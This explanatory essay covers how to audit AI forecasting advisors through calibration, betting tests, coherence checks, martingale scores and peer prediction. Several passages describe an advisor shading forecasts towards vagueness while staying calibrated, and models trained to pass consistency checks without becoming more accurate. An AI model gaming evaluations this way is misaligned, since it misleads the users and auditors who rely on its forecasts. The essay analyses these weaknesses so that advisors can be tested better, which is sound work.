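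In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2026) work out how far such shading can go. Over a long record, a calibrated advisor can give the same forecast to cases with different probabilities, but it can't make its forecasts more extreme than the truth. In one of their examples, a financial platform knows each day that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. Users spend more time on the platform when they are unsure, but the platform also gains reputation from precise forecasts. Its best policy is to forecast 15% or 85%, swapping the low and high forecasts on one day in nine. The 15% forecasts then come true 15% of the time, because 8/9 × 5% + 1/9 × 95% = 15%.

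Jain and Perchet assume the penalty for failing the test is large enough to deter the advisor. They also find that users aren't necessarily safer if they ignore calibration and learn from their own gains and losses. Against a common class of learning methods, the advisor can do at least as well as it does against the calibration test, and sometimes better.

Blending cases does worsen an advisor's Brier score, which rises from 0.15 to 0.21 in the commission example. But a client who sees only the 0.21 can't tell whether the advisor is shading its forecasts or the projects are hard to predict. The client could tell by comparing the advisor's forecasts with an honest rival's for the same projects.

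### What carries over to AI advisors

The ignorant forecaster in these theorems chooses its forecasts to pass the test and learns each outcome before making the next forecast. An AI model with fixed weights gets no information about how its earlier claims turned out unless someone provides it, and the outcome of a claim about 2040 comes too late to help with the next one. Even with immediate feedback, Hart's procedure is guaranteed to bring the error down to 10 points only after about 1,000 forecasts. So there's little reason to worry that an AI advisor is running Foster and Vohra's procedure.

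A developer can easily improve a model's calibration without improving its knowledge. Foster and Hart suggest replacing each forecast with the frequency of past events that received the same forecast. If the model's 70% claims have come true 40% of the time, the developer changes the next 70% to 40%. This helps users, and in the long run it removes the calibration part of the Brier score, but it doesn't make the model better at distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. A calibration chart alone is therefore weak evidence of skill, particularly when it comes from the company selling the advice.

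Shading may also occur in AI advisors, because it doesn't require a deliberate plan. If a company tuned an advisor to keep users engaged, the advisor could drift towards vaguer forecasts while staying calibrated. Jain and Perchet's result shows that a calibration test doesn't prevent this, but it isn't evidence that any existing product does it.

### Testing by betting

A more demanding test lets a sceptic bet against the advisor at the advisor's own odds. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) proposes this as a general way to test probabilities. The sceptic starts with one unit of play money, places each bet before the outcome is known, and never risks more than the current total. The factor by which the money grows measures the evidence against the advisor.

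Suppose the advisor assigns probability p to an event and the sceptic thinks it should be q. The sceptic puts a share q of their capital on the event and the rest against it. Their capital is then multiplied by q/p if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − p) if it doesn't, which is the likelihood ratio between the two claims. The questions can be completely different, as in this invented record.

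| Event | Advisor | Sceptic | Happened? | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merger closes by June | 90% | 70% | No | 3 |
| Strike ends within a week | 60% | 40% | Yes | 2 |
| Regulator approves a drug | 20% | 40% | Yes | 4 |
| Central bank cuts rates | 85% | 70% | No | 8 |
| Bridge opens on time | 80% | 60% | Yes | 6 |

*Logic of subjective probability* (Vovk, 2023) gives a scale on which a capital between about 3 and 10 is substantial evidence against the forecaster, and a capital above 100 is decisive. If the advisor's probabilities are right, the chance that the sceptic ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the betting lasts. The sceptic can therefore stop at any time, or add new questions, without invalidating the test.

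Betting can also expose a forecaster who says 50% every day when it rains every other day. A sceptic who notices the pattern can bet everything each day and double the money, ending the week with more than 100 times the starting stake. *Bet on Features* (2026) uses the same principle to audit forecasters continuously, looking for errors linked to particular features of the cases. But a sceptic who fails to make money may just be bad at betting, so the failure is reassuring only if capable people have tried hard to win.

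The sceptic also has to keep the betting strategy private. In the *Defensive forecasting* version of the game, the sceptic buys s tickets at price p, so the sceptic's capital changes by s(y − p), where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. If the sceptic buys at low prices, sells at high ones, and changes the amount smoothly in between, then at some price the sceptic will do neither. A forecaster who knows the strategy can always name that price, which leaves the sceptic's capital unchanged.

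Questions that are open at the same time need more care. In the earlier example of mpox in 15 countries, suppose an advisor correctly gives each country a 10% chance, and either all of them or none will detect the strain. A sceptic who puts 20% on each country and multiplies the payoffs has a 10% chance of ending with about 33,000 times the starting capital, even though the advisor made no mistake. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) deals with this problem for forecasts that look several periods ahead, by either changing the rule for when to stop or reducing the sceptic's winnings.

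For distant events, Vovk lets the sceptic trade on revised forecasts. A sceptic who thinks the 7% for colds is too low can buy tickets now and sell them next year if the advisor has raised its figure to 10%. The sceptic can win or lose money long before 2040, but these early gains and losses depend on the advisor's later forecasts, not on what happens to colds.

### Contracts that only an expert would accept

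A user could try to deter ignorant advisors before they give any advice by putting real money at stake. Suppose a contract pays $100 for a set of forecasts but charges $1,000 if they fail a test that a true expert fails 5% of the time. The expert expects to make $50. If the test is manipulable, an ignorant advisor can randomise its forecasts and have almost the same chance of passing, so it will sign too. Olszewski and Sandroni show that with a nonmanipulable test, an ignorant advisor will refuse if it judges the contract by the worst case, but a less pessimistic one may accept.

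*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) explains why such contracts usually fail. A charlatan can hold the same beliefs as an expert, so terms that attract every expert also attract every charlatan. This changes if experts differ from charlatans in their ability to find things out.

One of their examples has two theories about an outcome, such as whether a clinical trial will succeed. One gives success a 75% chance and the other 25%. The advisor names the outcome it thinks less likely and pays a penalty if that outcome happens. Using invented amounts, say the fee is $460, the penalty is $1,000, and an expert can run a $50 pilot study that points to the right theory 75% of the time.

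A charlatan that finds the two theories equally plausible has a 50% chance of paying the penalty, so it expects to lose $40 and refuses the contract. An expert with the same beliefs can run the study first, which cuts that chance to 37.5%. It expects to make 460 − 375 − 50 = $35 and accepts. But a charlatan that is certain of one theory sees only a 25% chance of paying the penalty, so it also accepts. Whitmeyer and Zhang prove that no contract can attract every expert and deter every charlatan. The charlatans that accept are the confident ones, which is a serious weakness if an AI advisor is overconfident.

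### Insuring the user

*Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (Zhao and Ermon, 2020) instead proposes that the forecaster compensate users for errors in individual probabilities. For example, a firm might have to decide whether to order equipment before it knows if it will get a building permit. If it orders now, it will gain $100,000 with the permit and lose $60,000 without it. An AI advisor gives the permit a 70% chance, so the expected gain from ordering now is 0.7 × 100,000 − 0.3 × 60,000 = $52,000.

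The firm can protect itself against a wrong probability by betting with the advisor's provider. Its two possible results differ by $160,000, so it agrees to pay 30% of that ($48,000) if the permit is granted and to receive 70% ($112,000) if it isn't.

| | Permit granted | Permit refused |
|---|---|---|
| Result of ordering | +$100,000 | −$60,000 |
| Payment from the provider | −$48,000 | +$112,000 |
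| Firm's total | +$52,000 | +$52,000 |

The firm now gets the promised $52,000 either way, and nobody has to find out the true probability for the wager to work. If 70% is right, the provider breaks even on average. If the true chance is 50%, the provider can expect to lose 0.5 × 112,000 − 0.5 × 48,000 = $32,000, which is the 20-point error multiplied by $160,000.

Customers could exploit the scheme. A firm that already knows the permit will be refused can bet just to collect $112,000. Zhao and Ermon therefore let the forecaster add a margin to its probability and adjust it based on past gains and losses. A margin of 5 points would cost the firm $8,000 and leave it with $44,000. They prove that the forecaster's average loss then shrinks towards zero even if customers try to exploit it, but only slowly, over a large number of bets.

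Zhao and Ermon tested the idea on flight delays, using a large airline's 2015 records and simulated passengers. Offering the bets made cautious passengers more willing to fly, which increased both the airline's revenue and the combined benefit to airline and passengers. Flights provide many similar cases, but the scheme doesn't strictly need them. A provider can offset a loss on a bet about a permit with a gain on a bet about a merger, as long as one event, such as a recession, doesn't make most of its claims go wrong together.

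The insurance also removes the firm's financial reason to fight for its permit. And if the provider keeps the profits, it may prefer to give pessimistic estimates. If it says 50% when the true chance is 70%, the insured firm gets only $20,000 and the provider can expect to make $32,000. Competing advisors could limit this by offering better odds.

### Who pays when the advisor is a model

Play money is enough to gather evidence against an AI advisor, but compensating a user takes real money, and a model has none. The company that develops or sells the advisor is the obvious one to provide it, because it can improve the model and may know from internal tests where the model is weak. If the company will insure claims about permits but not about treaties, users can infer that it may trust the advisor less on treaties. An outside insurer could pay instead, and would have a reason to audit the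 advisor before setting a price.

A company with little money is a poor guarantor because bankruptcy limits what it can lose, so it might sign contracts that a richer company would refuse. A limit on the penalty also weakens the incentive to do research. In the clinical trial example, the pilot study reduces the risk of the penalty by 12.5 percentage points for an expert who starts out undecided, so the $50 study is worth running only if the penalty is above $400. Reputation can add to what the company could lose, but it doesn't repay the user. Zhao and Ermon leave the moral and legal questions to future work.

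This insurance wouldn't work for some users, even with a rich provider. Someone who donated to Intercept because of the 7% estimate would have to pay the provider if colds halved. But the benefit of fewer colds would go to the public, so the donor would receive no money to pay with. Both sides would also have to set money aside until 2040.

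## Checking an advisor's claims against one another

Some combinations of bets win whatever happens, so they can expose inconsistent probability claims before the event. Suppose an AI advisor gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. It should then be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the first party wins, and 60 cents for the same ticket on the second. A sceptic who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, because the parties can't both win. The advisor loses at least 20 cents whatever the result, so at least one of its claims must be too high.

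De Finetti proved that the converse also holds. As Andrews (2026) explains in *Revealed Rationality*, if no combination of bets guarantees a loss, then some probability distribution fits all of the advisor's numbers. An auditor who searches every possible combination of bets on a set of claims therefore learns everything that coherence can reveal about that set. In practice, the auditor asks related questions and checks relations like these:

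| Relation | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Partition: exactly one of several events must happen | The probabilities add up to 1 |
| Implication: A can't happen without B | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) |

Language models often fail even the simplest consistency check, which is whether the probabilities they give a claim and its negation add up to 100%. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, asked GPT-4o for the probability of each of 100 claims and of its negation. For 59 of the claims, the two probabilities added up to less than 90% or more than 110%.

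### Measuring inconsistency

Economists call a set of bets that guarantees a profit a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the largest profit a bettor can guarantee with tickets whose face values add up to a dollar. In the election example, the bettor sells a 50-cent ticket on each party, collects 60 cents and pays out at most 50, so the measure is 0.10. This is also the smallest change that could make the claims coherent. Moving both from 60% to 50% would do it, and any repair must move at least one claim by ten points or more. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds this value for any set of related claims.

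Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a measure based on the log score. The bettor names a coherent set of probabilities and wins the amount by which their log score beats the advisor's. The measure is the largest win the bettor can guarantee. If one of the two parties must win, a bettor who says 50% for each gains

ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.041

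whichever party it is. An incoherent advisor is thus certain to score worse than some coherent rival. If an advisor gives a claim probability a and its negation probability b, the measure is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Paleka and colleagues count a value of 0.01 or more as a failure. Two answers that should total 100% get about that value if they are 50% and 60%. The measure is stricter near 0% and 100%. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss the total by ten points, but their value is 0.057, more than five times as high.

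### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues collected 242 questions from Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that software had generated from news articles, all of which resolved between May and August 2024. GPT-4o then turned these into sets of logically related questions, such as a question and its negation, or two questions with their "and" and "or" combinations. A model rated how relevant paired questions were to each other, to avoid combining unrelated topics such as SpaceX's value and Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another step rejected sets with faulty logic.

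Eight language models, with and without written reasoning, answered each question separately. The table shows how strongly their average violations correlated with their Brier scores. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | Platform questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "And" combinations | 0.68 | 0.54 |
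| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The differences between checks may arise because a forecaster can pass some of them by always answering 50%. This strategy passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and expected evidence. It fails the conditional probability check, because 50% of 50% is 25%. On the news questions, the three checks it fails had the highest correlations, between 0.63 and 0.75. An auditor should therefore favour checks that this strategy fails.

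Models that do well on one kind of test also tend to do well on others. Error rates on the general-knowledge test MMLU had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two sets of questions, not far below the correlations for all ten consistency checks combined. With only eight models, it is hard to say how much the checks add to what an auditor could learn from an ordinary exam.

Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relationship between coherence and accuracy in a narrower test of 15 newer models. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock, then asked 14 separate questions about the next day's return, such as whether it would fall inside or outside a certain range. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for the most coherent model to 0.199 for the least, while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings on the two measures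 had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have improved their Brier scores.

An advisor's measured consistency depends heavily on how the auditor asks the questions. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, the most coherent model's remaining inconsistency almost disappeared. Irrelevant remarks from the person asking increased inconsistency, and reporting a gut feeling of around 70% increased it much more than mentioning having had coffee that morning. Averaging five answers to each question reduced inconsistency only a little, because 95% of the answers were identical every time. An auditor should ask each question in a new session, since a model that sees them all together can simply make the numbers add up.

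These tests also work on distant events. Andrews and Sarkar asked about daily returns two, five and ten years ahead. The same model's guaranteed profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, over three times the figure for next-day returns.

### Reconciling related forecasts

Finding an inconsistency doesn't show which number to change. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, imagine a forecaster that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The smallest repair moves both to 45%. If the true probabilities are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was exactly right and the repair makes it wrong. The total squared error still falls, from 0.04 to 0.025, as it always does with this kind of repair, but a user who asked only the first question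 gets a worse forecast.

Paleka and colleagues tried automatic repairs on a small OpenAI model. The repairs made its forecasts more consistent on the relations they used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other relations or more accurate.

Yuan and colleagues' method also uses the reasons behind each number. Perhaps the 40% came from thinking about party politics and the 50% from thinking about the economy. Someone who reads both arguments can judge how much weight each deserves.

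The method has three steps. First, a language model writes questions related to the original: its negation, a set of alternatives that cover every outcome, and a chain of increasingly general events. Together with the original, these make a group of about seven questions on average. Second, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 searches the web and answers each question separately, giving a probability and the reasons for it. Third, a much smaller model reads the whole group, including the reasons, and revises each probability. Yuan and colleagues trained this smaller model with three penalties of about equal weight, for a poor Brier score, inconsistency, and moving far from the original forecasts.

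They trained it on older ForecastBench questions and tested it on 243 market questions and 1,344 dataset questions released between May and July 2026. The Brier score fell from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3% (p = 0.001). Violations fell by 89% for negations, 90% for larger partitions and 83% for chains of implications. The next table compares the full method with alternatives and with versions that lack one component. Negative numbers are improvements on the original forecasts.

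| Method | Brier score | Negation and partition violations | Implication violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Smallest repair that makes the numbers consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make the numbers consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Full method without the written reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
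| Full method without the inconsistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Ten forecasts of one question in place of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

The written reasons clearly matter, since the gain in accuracy shrinks from 9.3% to 2.7% without them. Consistency seems to have contributed little to accuracy. The model did as well without the inconsistency penalty, and almost as well when it was given ten attempts at one question and no related questions. Neither result differs significantly from the full method's. A plain average of ten forecasts, with no extra training, was also not significantly less accurate than the full method (p = 0.21). The most likely explanation is that the small model learned to weigh several lines of reasoning about an event. The related questions and the penalty made its answers agree with one another, which is useful to anyone who has to act on more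 than one of them.

When told to reconcile the numbers, GPT-5.1 removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate. Users who try the same thing may get a similar result.

The negated questions also show how much wording can matter. GPT-5.1's original forecasts had a Brier score of 0.152 on the questions as first written and 0.176 on their negations. Both sets concern the same events, so a coherent forecaster would have scored the same on both. After reconciliation, the scores were 0.138 and 0.141.

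### Revisions over time

An advisor's claims should also be consistent with the claims it expects to make later. Suppose an advisor gives a 7% chance of halving colds and knows that a trial will report next year. It gives the trial a 20% chance of good results, which would raise its forecast to 23%. Bad results would lower the forecast to 3%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 23% + 0.8 × 3% = 7%. If good results would instead raise the forecast to 43%, the average would be 11%, and the advisor should already be saying 11%.

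A rational forecaster must expect its next revision to be zero on average. People often say, less exactly, that it can't predict the revision's direction. In the example, the forecast will probably fall, but a large, unlikely rise balances the small, likely fall. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test that needs no outcomes. They collect many pairs of earlier and later probabilities and fit the line

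later − earlier = β₀ + β₁ × earlier + error.

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. A rational forecaster's revisions average zero whatever the starting probability, so the slope should be zero. A positive slope means high probabilities tend to rise and low ones to fall, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a score of 0.05, two forecasts that start 20 points apart end up 21 points apart on average. A negative slope means forecasts drift towards the middle.

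He et al. tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of problem: forecasting questions, opinions from a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds, and decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. A separate model read the reasoning and estimated what probability the reasoning supported at each step.

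With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and problem had positive scores. The average was 0.037 per step for forecasting, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for opinions. Telling a model to consider that it might be wrong made little difference overall. In the forecasting debates, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

On the forecasting questions, combinations with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. But these forecasters were weak. With step-by-step reasoning, a Martingale Score near zero went with a Brier score only slightly better than always answering 50% would earn, and a Martingale Score of 0.04 went with a worse one. He and colleagues found no such link among the decisions about conference papers. So the Martingale Score may help an auditor compare ways of running a model, but there is little evidence yet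 that it can rank today's best forecasters, and it can't show whether a particular claim is accurate.

The score is also sensitive to measurement error. If the model that reads the reasoning overestimates a belief at one step, its next estimate will probably be lower, which looks like a reversal. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, simulated a perfectly rational agent and added such errors. The usual formula gave it a score of −0.035, as if it overreacted to evidence. A corrected version, which uses the belief from one step further back to cancel the error, gave 0.002. These errors push scores down, so they can't explain He and colleagues' positive ones.

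Akke and colleagues then used the corrected score on five newer models that chose chemistry and biology experiments and saw the results after each round. These models overreacted to new data and showed no entrenchment. The models in He and colleagues' experiments only reasoned about information they already had. An advisor could therefore become entrenched in a view while reasoning and still change its forecast too much when it receives new data.

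The Martingale Score requires many claims, but a related test works on a single claim. Akke and colleagues also use a result by the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, which limits how much a rational forecaster's beliefs should move. If a forecaster starts at probability p on a yes-or-no question, the squares of all later revisions should sum to no more than p(1 − p) on average. At 7%, that is 0.065. Suppose an advisor's forecast for colds goes from 7% to 40% and back three times. The squares of those six revisions sum to 0.65, ten times the limit. A rational forecaster has at most a 10% chance of moving that much, so the swings are some evidence against the advisor years before the question resolves. The auditor should average several answers on each date, because random variation between answers would otherwise count as movement.

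### Checking the forecast for colds

The 7% forecast for respiratory infections in this table is real. The other answers are invented examples of what an auditor might get by asking the same advisor related questions in separate sessions.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will infections be down by half in some year up to 2040? | 7% |
| Will that fail to happen? | 90% |
| Will they be down by half in some year up to 2035? | 3% |
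| Will they be down by a quarter in some year up to 2040? | 6% |
| Will regulators approve a broad preventative in time to matter? | 40% |
| If they do, will infections halve? | 20% |
| If they don't, will infections halve? | 2% |

The 2035 answer is consistent with the first, since the earlier deadline is harder to meet. The answer about a quarter is too low, because infections can't halve without also falling by a quarter. The first two answers add up to 97%, so a sceptic could buy a ticket on each for 97 cents in total and collect a dollar. The last three answers imply a different chance of halving:

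0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%.

These inconsistent answers are a serious problem for a donor who would support Intercept at 8% or more. The direct answer of 7% is too low, but the negated question implies 10% and the answers about approval imply 9.2%, which are both high enough. Paleka and colleagues' measure gives the 7% and 90% pair a value of only 0.003, well under their threshold for failure. That threshold suits comparisons between models, but a donor should care about any inconsistency that would change the decision.

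The checks show the donor which questions to investigate, but not which answer is wrong. Lowering the chance of approval to about 28% would bring the total back to 7%, and so would lowering the chance of halving after approval to 14.5%. The donor could also keep both and raise the headline figure. One question to investigate is whether 40% is too high for approval. It is close to the base rate for vaccine programmes with a company involved, but Intercept may belong with the programmes that have none, which succeed much less often.

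The questions' wording needs checking as carefully as the arithmetic. If the 2040 question asked only about the rate in that year, a higher probability for the 2035 question would not be a mistake, because infections could halve by 2034 and then rise again.

### Coherent but wrong

An advisor can pass every consistency check and still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that every stock price will rise by exactly 150%. No set of questions about stock prices would expose an inconsistency in this forecaster's answers. Two coherent advisors can also disagree, and resolving their disagreement requires other methods.

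Developers can also produce coherence without improving the forecasts much. Software can change each set of answers just enough to make them coherent, but in Yuan and colleagues' test this improved the Brier score by less than 3%. If developers reward coherence in training, a model may learn to pass the usual checks without learning anything about the world. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary look for checks that the model will fail. An auditor could similarly keep the related questions secret and change them often.

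The evidence that consistent forecasters are more accurate also comes from ordinary questions, which resolved within months or, for the stock returns, within a day. Paleka and colleagues have published 3,000 checks based on questions that resolve by 2028. Auditors can use them to compare advisors' consistency now, but they must wait for the questions to resolve to see whether the more consistent advisors also answered them more accurately.

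## Comparing advisors when the outcome is unknown

A user who can't wait for an outcome can compare one advisor's claim with another's. Astral Codex Ten did this for the question about colds, and took it as a good sign that the two AI systems and the human superforecaster gave similar figures. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the second system was to agree if the first was wrong.

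Suppose a donor thinks the first system's figure has a 70% chance of being good, meaning close to what the evidence supports. The donor also expects a second system to agree with a good figure 90% of the time. If the second system would agree with a bad figure only 10% of the time, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 9 to 1 and raises the donor's confidence from 70% to 95%. But if the two systems are so similar that the second would agree with a bad figure 80% of the time, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1, and the donor's confidence rises to 72%.

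These two systems could easily have a lot in common. According to Astral Codex Ten, an AI forecaster is usually a leading model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with research software built around it. The two companies may therefore be using the same model, and both systems search the same web. Their agreement is still decent evidence against accidental errors, such as one system misreading a source, but it is much weaker evidence against a mistake that both could have learned from the same texts.

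### How correlated are models' errors?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The errors had an average correlation of 0.77 between models, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to a single oracle with some noise.

That number overstates how much the models' forecasts have in common, because both errors in each pair are calculated by subtracting the same outcome. If two advisors chose their forecasts at random and independently, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, on questions where half the events happen, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. It is more informative that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average.

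Correlating the forecasts themselves avoids this problem. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven language models gave probabilities for 104 football matches, and the average correlation between two models' probabilities was 0.943. Averaging all seven improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 compared with the average model. The gain was small because it depends only on how much the forecasts differ. For two forecasts a and b, the gain is (a − b)²/4 whatever the outcome, so averaging the two systems' 7% and 8.8% for colds improves the score by 0.00008.

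But two excellent forecasters would also agree closely. Researchers separate shared knowledge from shared error by looking at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of these questions, where random choice would give 13%, and 60% of the time on another. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

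Some of this overlap comes from the questions, since a tempting wrong option also misleads people who answer independently. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's agreement with how strongly the wrong options attract other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) made a similar correction for GPT-4.1 and Claude models. In one comparison, which covered only 12 shared mistakes, the excess of matching errors wasn't statistically significant. Both models were confident in those wrong answers, so their confidence couldn't be used to spot the errors.

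A second opinion on a forecast is more useful when it comes from a model whose forecasts tend to differ from the first model's. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that extra forecasts from the same or similar models add little, and that Grok 4 was unusually valuable in a group because its forecasts were less like those of the other leading models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that discussion makes groups of different models more accurate, but not groups of copies of one model, and that giving each model different evidence prevents herding.

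The human superforecaster's 5 to 10% is probably more useful to the donor than Preseen's 8.8%, since people and models reason differently. But it isn't fully independent of the models' estimates either. Spiro found that in five subject areas, people's biases before ChatGPT closely resembled the models' biases (a correlation of 0.87), which suggests that models picked them up from human writing. This evidence is weak because it covers only five areas.

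### What disagreement can establish

If one advisor gives a treaty a 20% chance and another gives it 60%, at least one of them is off by 20 points or more, whatever the right figure is. A single outcome can't settle which advisor is off, but it can be settled by checking their forecasts against the outcomes of many questions on which they disagree.

*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023) turns this into an algorithm. In an invented example, two advisors have each given probabilities for 1,000 planning applications whose results are now known, and they differ by more than 20 percentage points on 200 of them. The auditor sorts those 200 into two groups according to which advisor gave the higher probability.

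| Group | Cases | Advisor A's average | Advisor B's average | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher by over 20 points | 120 | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| B higher by over 20 points | 80 | 30% | 55% | 50% |

Within each group the two averages must be more than 20 points apart, so the share approved must be more than 10 points away from at least one of them. The average over the group is enough to show that at least one advisor is wrong, even if the auditor doesn't know the right probability for any single application.

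The algorithm then corrects the worst error, measured by the group's share of all cases times the squared gap. For advisor A in the first group, this is 0.12 × 0.2² = 0.0048, the largest value in the table. The auditor subtracts 20 points from A's forecasts for those 120 cases, which improves A's Brier score by the same amount. The auditor then repeats the process on the remaining disagreements until the advisors differ markedly on only a small share of the cases.

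The corrections must eventually stop, because each one lowers an advisor's Brier score by a minimum amount and the score can't fall below zero. If the advisors differ by more than ε on a share α of the cases, the larger of the two groups contains at least α/2 of all cases, and one advisor is off by at least ε/2 on average there. Correcting the worst error therefore lowers one advisor's Brier score by at least (α/2)(ε/2)² = αε²/8. Roth and colleagues conclude that two people who accept the same data can't go on disagreeing about most individual probabilities unless they refuse to correct their models.

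The method also lets anyone outside challenge an advisor by naming a group of cases on which they think its forecasts are wrong. The auditor rejects the challenge if the group is too small or the forecasts match the outcomes, and otherwise corrects the forecasts. Roth and colleagues show that one modest set of outcomes is enough to judge a very large number of such challenges.

All of this requires outcomes for comparable cases that neither advisor saw in training. The number of cases needed for the full guarantee grows as 1/(α³ε²), so halving α, the permitted share of disagreements, takes eight times as many. Detecting large errors takes far fewer. In the first group above, 120 outcomes were enough to put A's average more than four standard errors from the truth. But the question about colds has no such group, for the same reason it has no calibration set.

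Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth, as Roth and colleagues point out. Two advisors who both forecast a 50% chance of rain every day have nothing to reconcile, even if it rains every other day. If a better forecaster joined them, the reconciliation process would start again.

They also consider Kasey, an imaginary person in the 1% of cases on which the reconciled models still disagree. They answer that such people are rare enough for society to give each one a panel of experts or the benefit of the doubt. This is reasonable for parole or insurance but less reassuring for one-off claims, because a treaty enforced by cryptographic checks is the kind of unusual case on which models would still differ.

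### Peer prediction

Other methods score advisors without using the outcome. They are meant for claims that resolve too late, or for events that would make any reward worthless. Lehmann (2025) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a forecaster whom a company will pay next quarter has a strong incentive to say that the company won't go bankrupt.

The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays people when their answers match, so they try to guess the common answer. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture does better by writing "lynx", because few others will know the species.

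Peer prediction removes this incentive by rewarding each advisor for how much its report improves a forecast of another advisor's report. Suppose regulators block 10% of mergers of a certain kind. Two advisors study different documents about one such merger, and each one's evidence points to the correct outcome 80% of the time. The first advisor finds signs that the regulator will block the merger. This raises its probability of a block to 31%, so it should expect the second advisor to report "no block" with a probability of 62%. Under output agreement, the first advisor would therefore do better to hide what it found and report "no block" too.

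Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use this payment:

score = ln P(second report given the first) − ln P(second report).

A scorer who knows the figures above expects the second advisor to report "block" 26% of the time. This rises to 38.5% if the first advisor reports "block" and falls to 21.6% if it reports "no block". Given what the first advisor has seen, its expected scores are:

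- for the honest "block": 0.385 × ln(0.385/0.26) + 0.615 × ln(0.615/0.74) = 0.037
- for the conventional "no block": 0.385 × ln(0.216/0.26) + 0.615 × ln(0.784/0.74) = −0.036

Honesty pays although the other advisor will probably say the opposite, because "block" becomes more likely than it was before.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, works without a scorer who knows these probabilities. Each person gives an answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores higher if it is more common than people predicted. If 30% of a group answer "block" when the group's average prediction was 15%, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69. Accurate predictions earn a separate reward. The method needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, so it can't directly elicit a figure such as 7%.

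Reciprocal scoring is simpler. Forecasters work in separate groups, and each group earns more the closer its median forecast is to the other group's median. Medians of good forecasters are usually fairly accurate, so a forecaster who expects the other group to get near the truth should try to do the same. Someone with unique information still has a reason to leave it out of their forecast.

### Self-resolving markets

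Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score each forecast against a later one. Forecasters report in turn, and each sees all the earlier reports. After every report the market closes with a small fixed probability, and the last forecast takes the place of the outcome. If that forecast is r, a forecaster who moved the market from p to q earns

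r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

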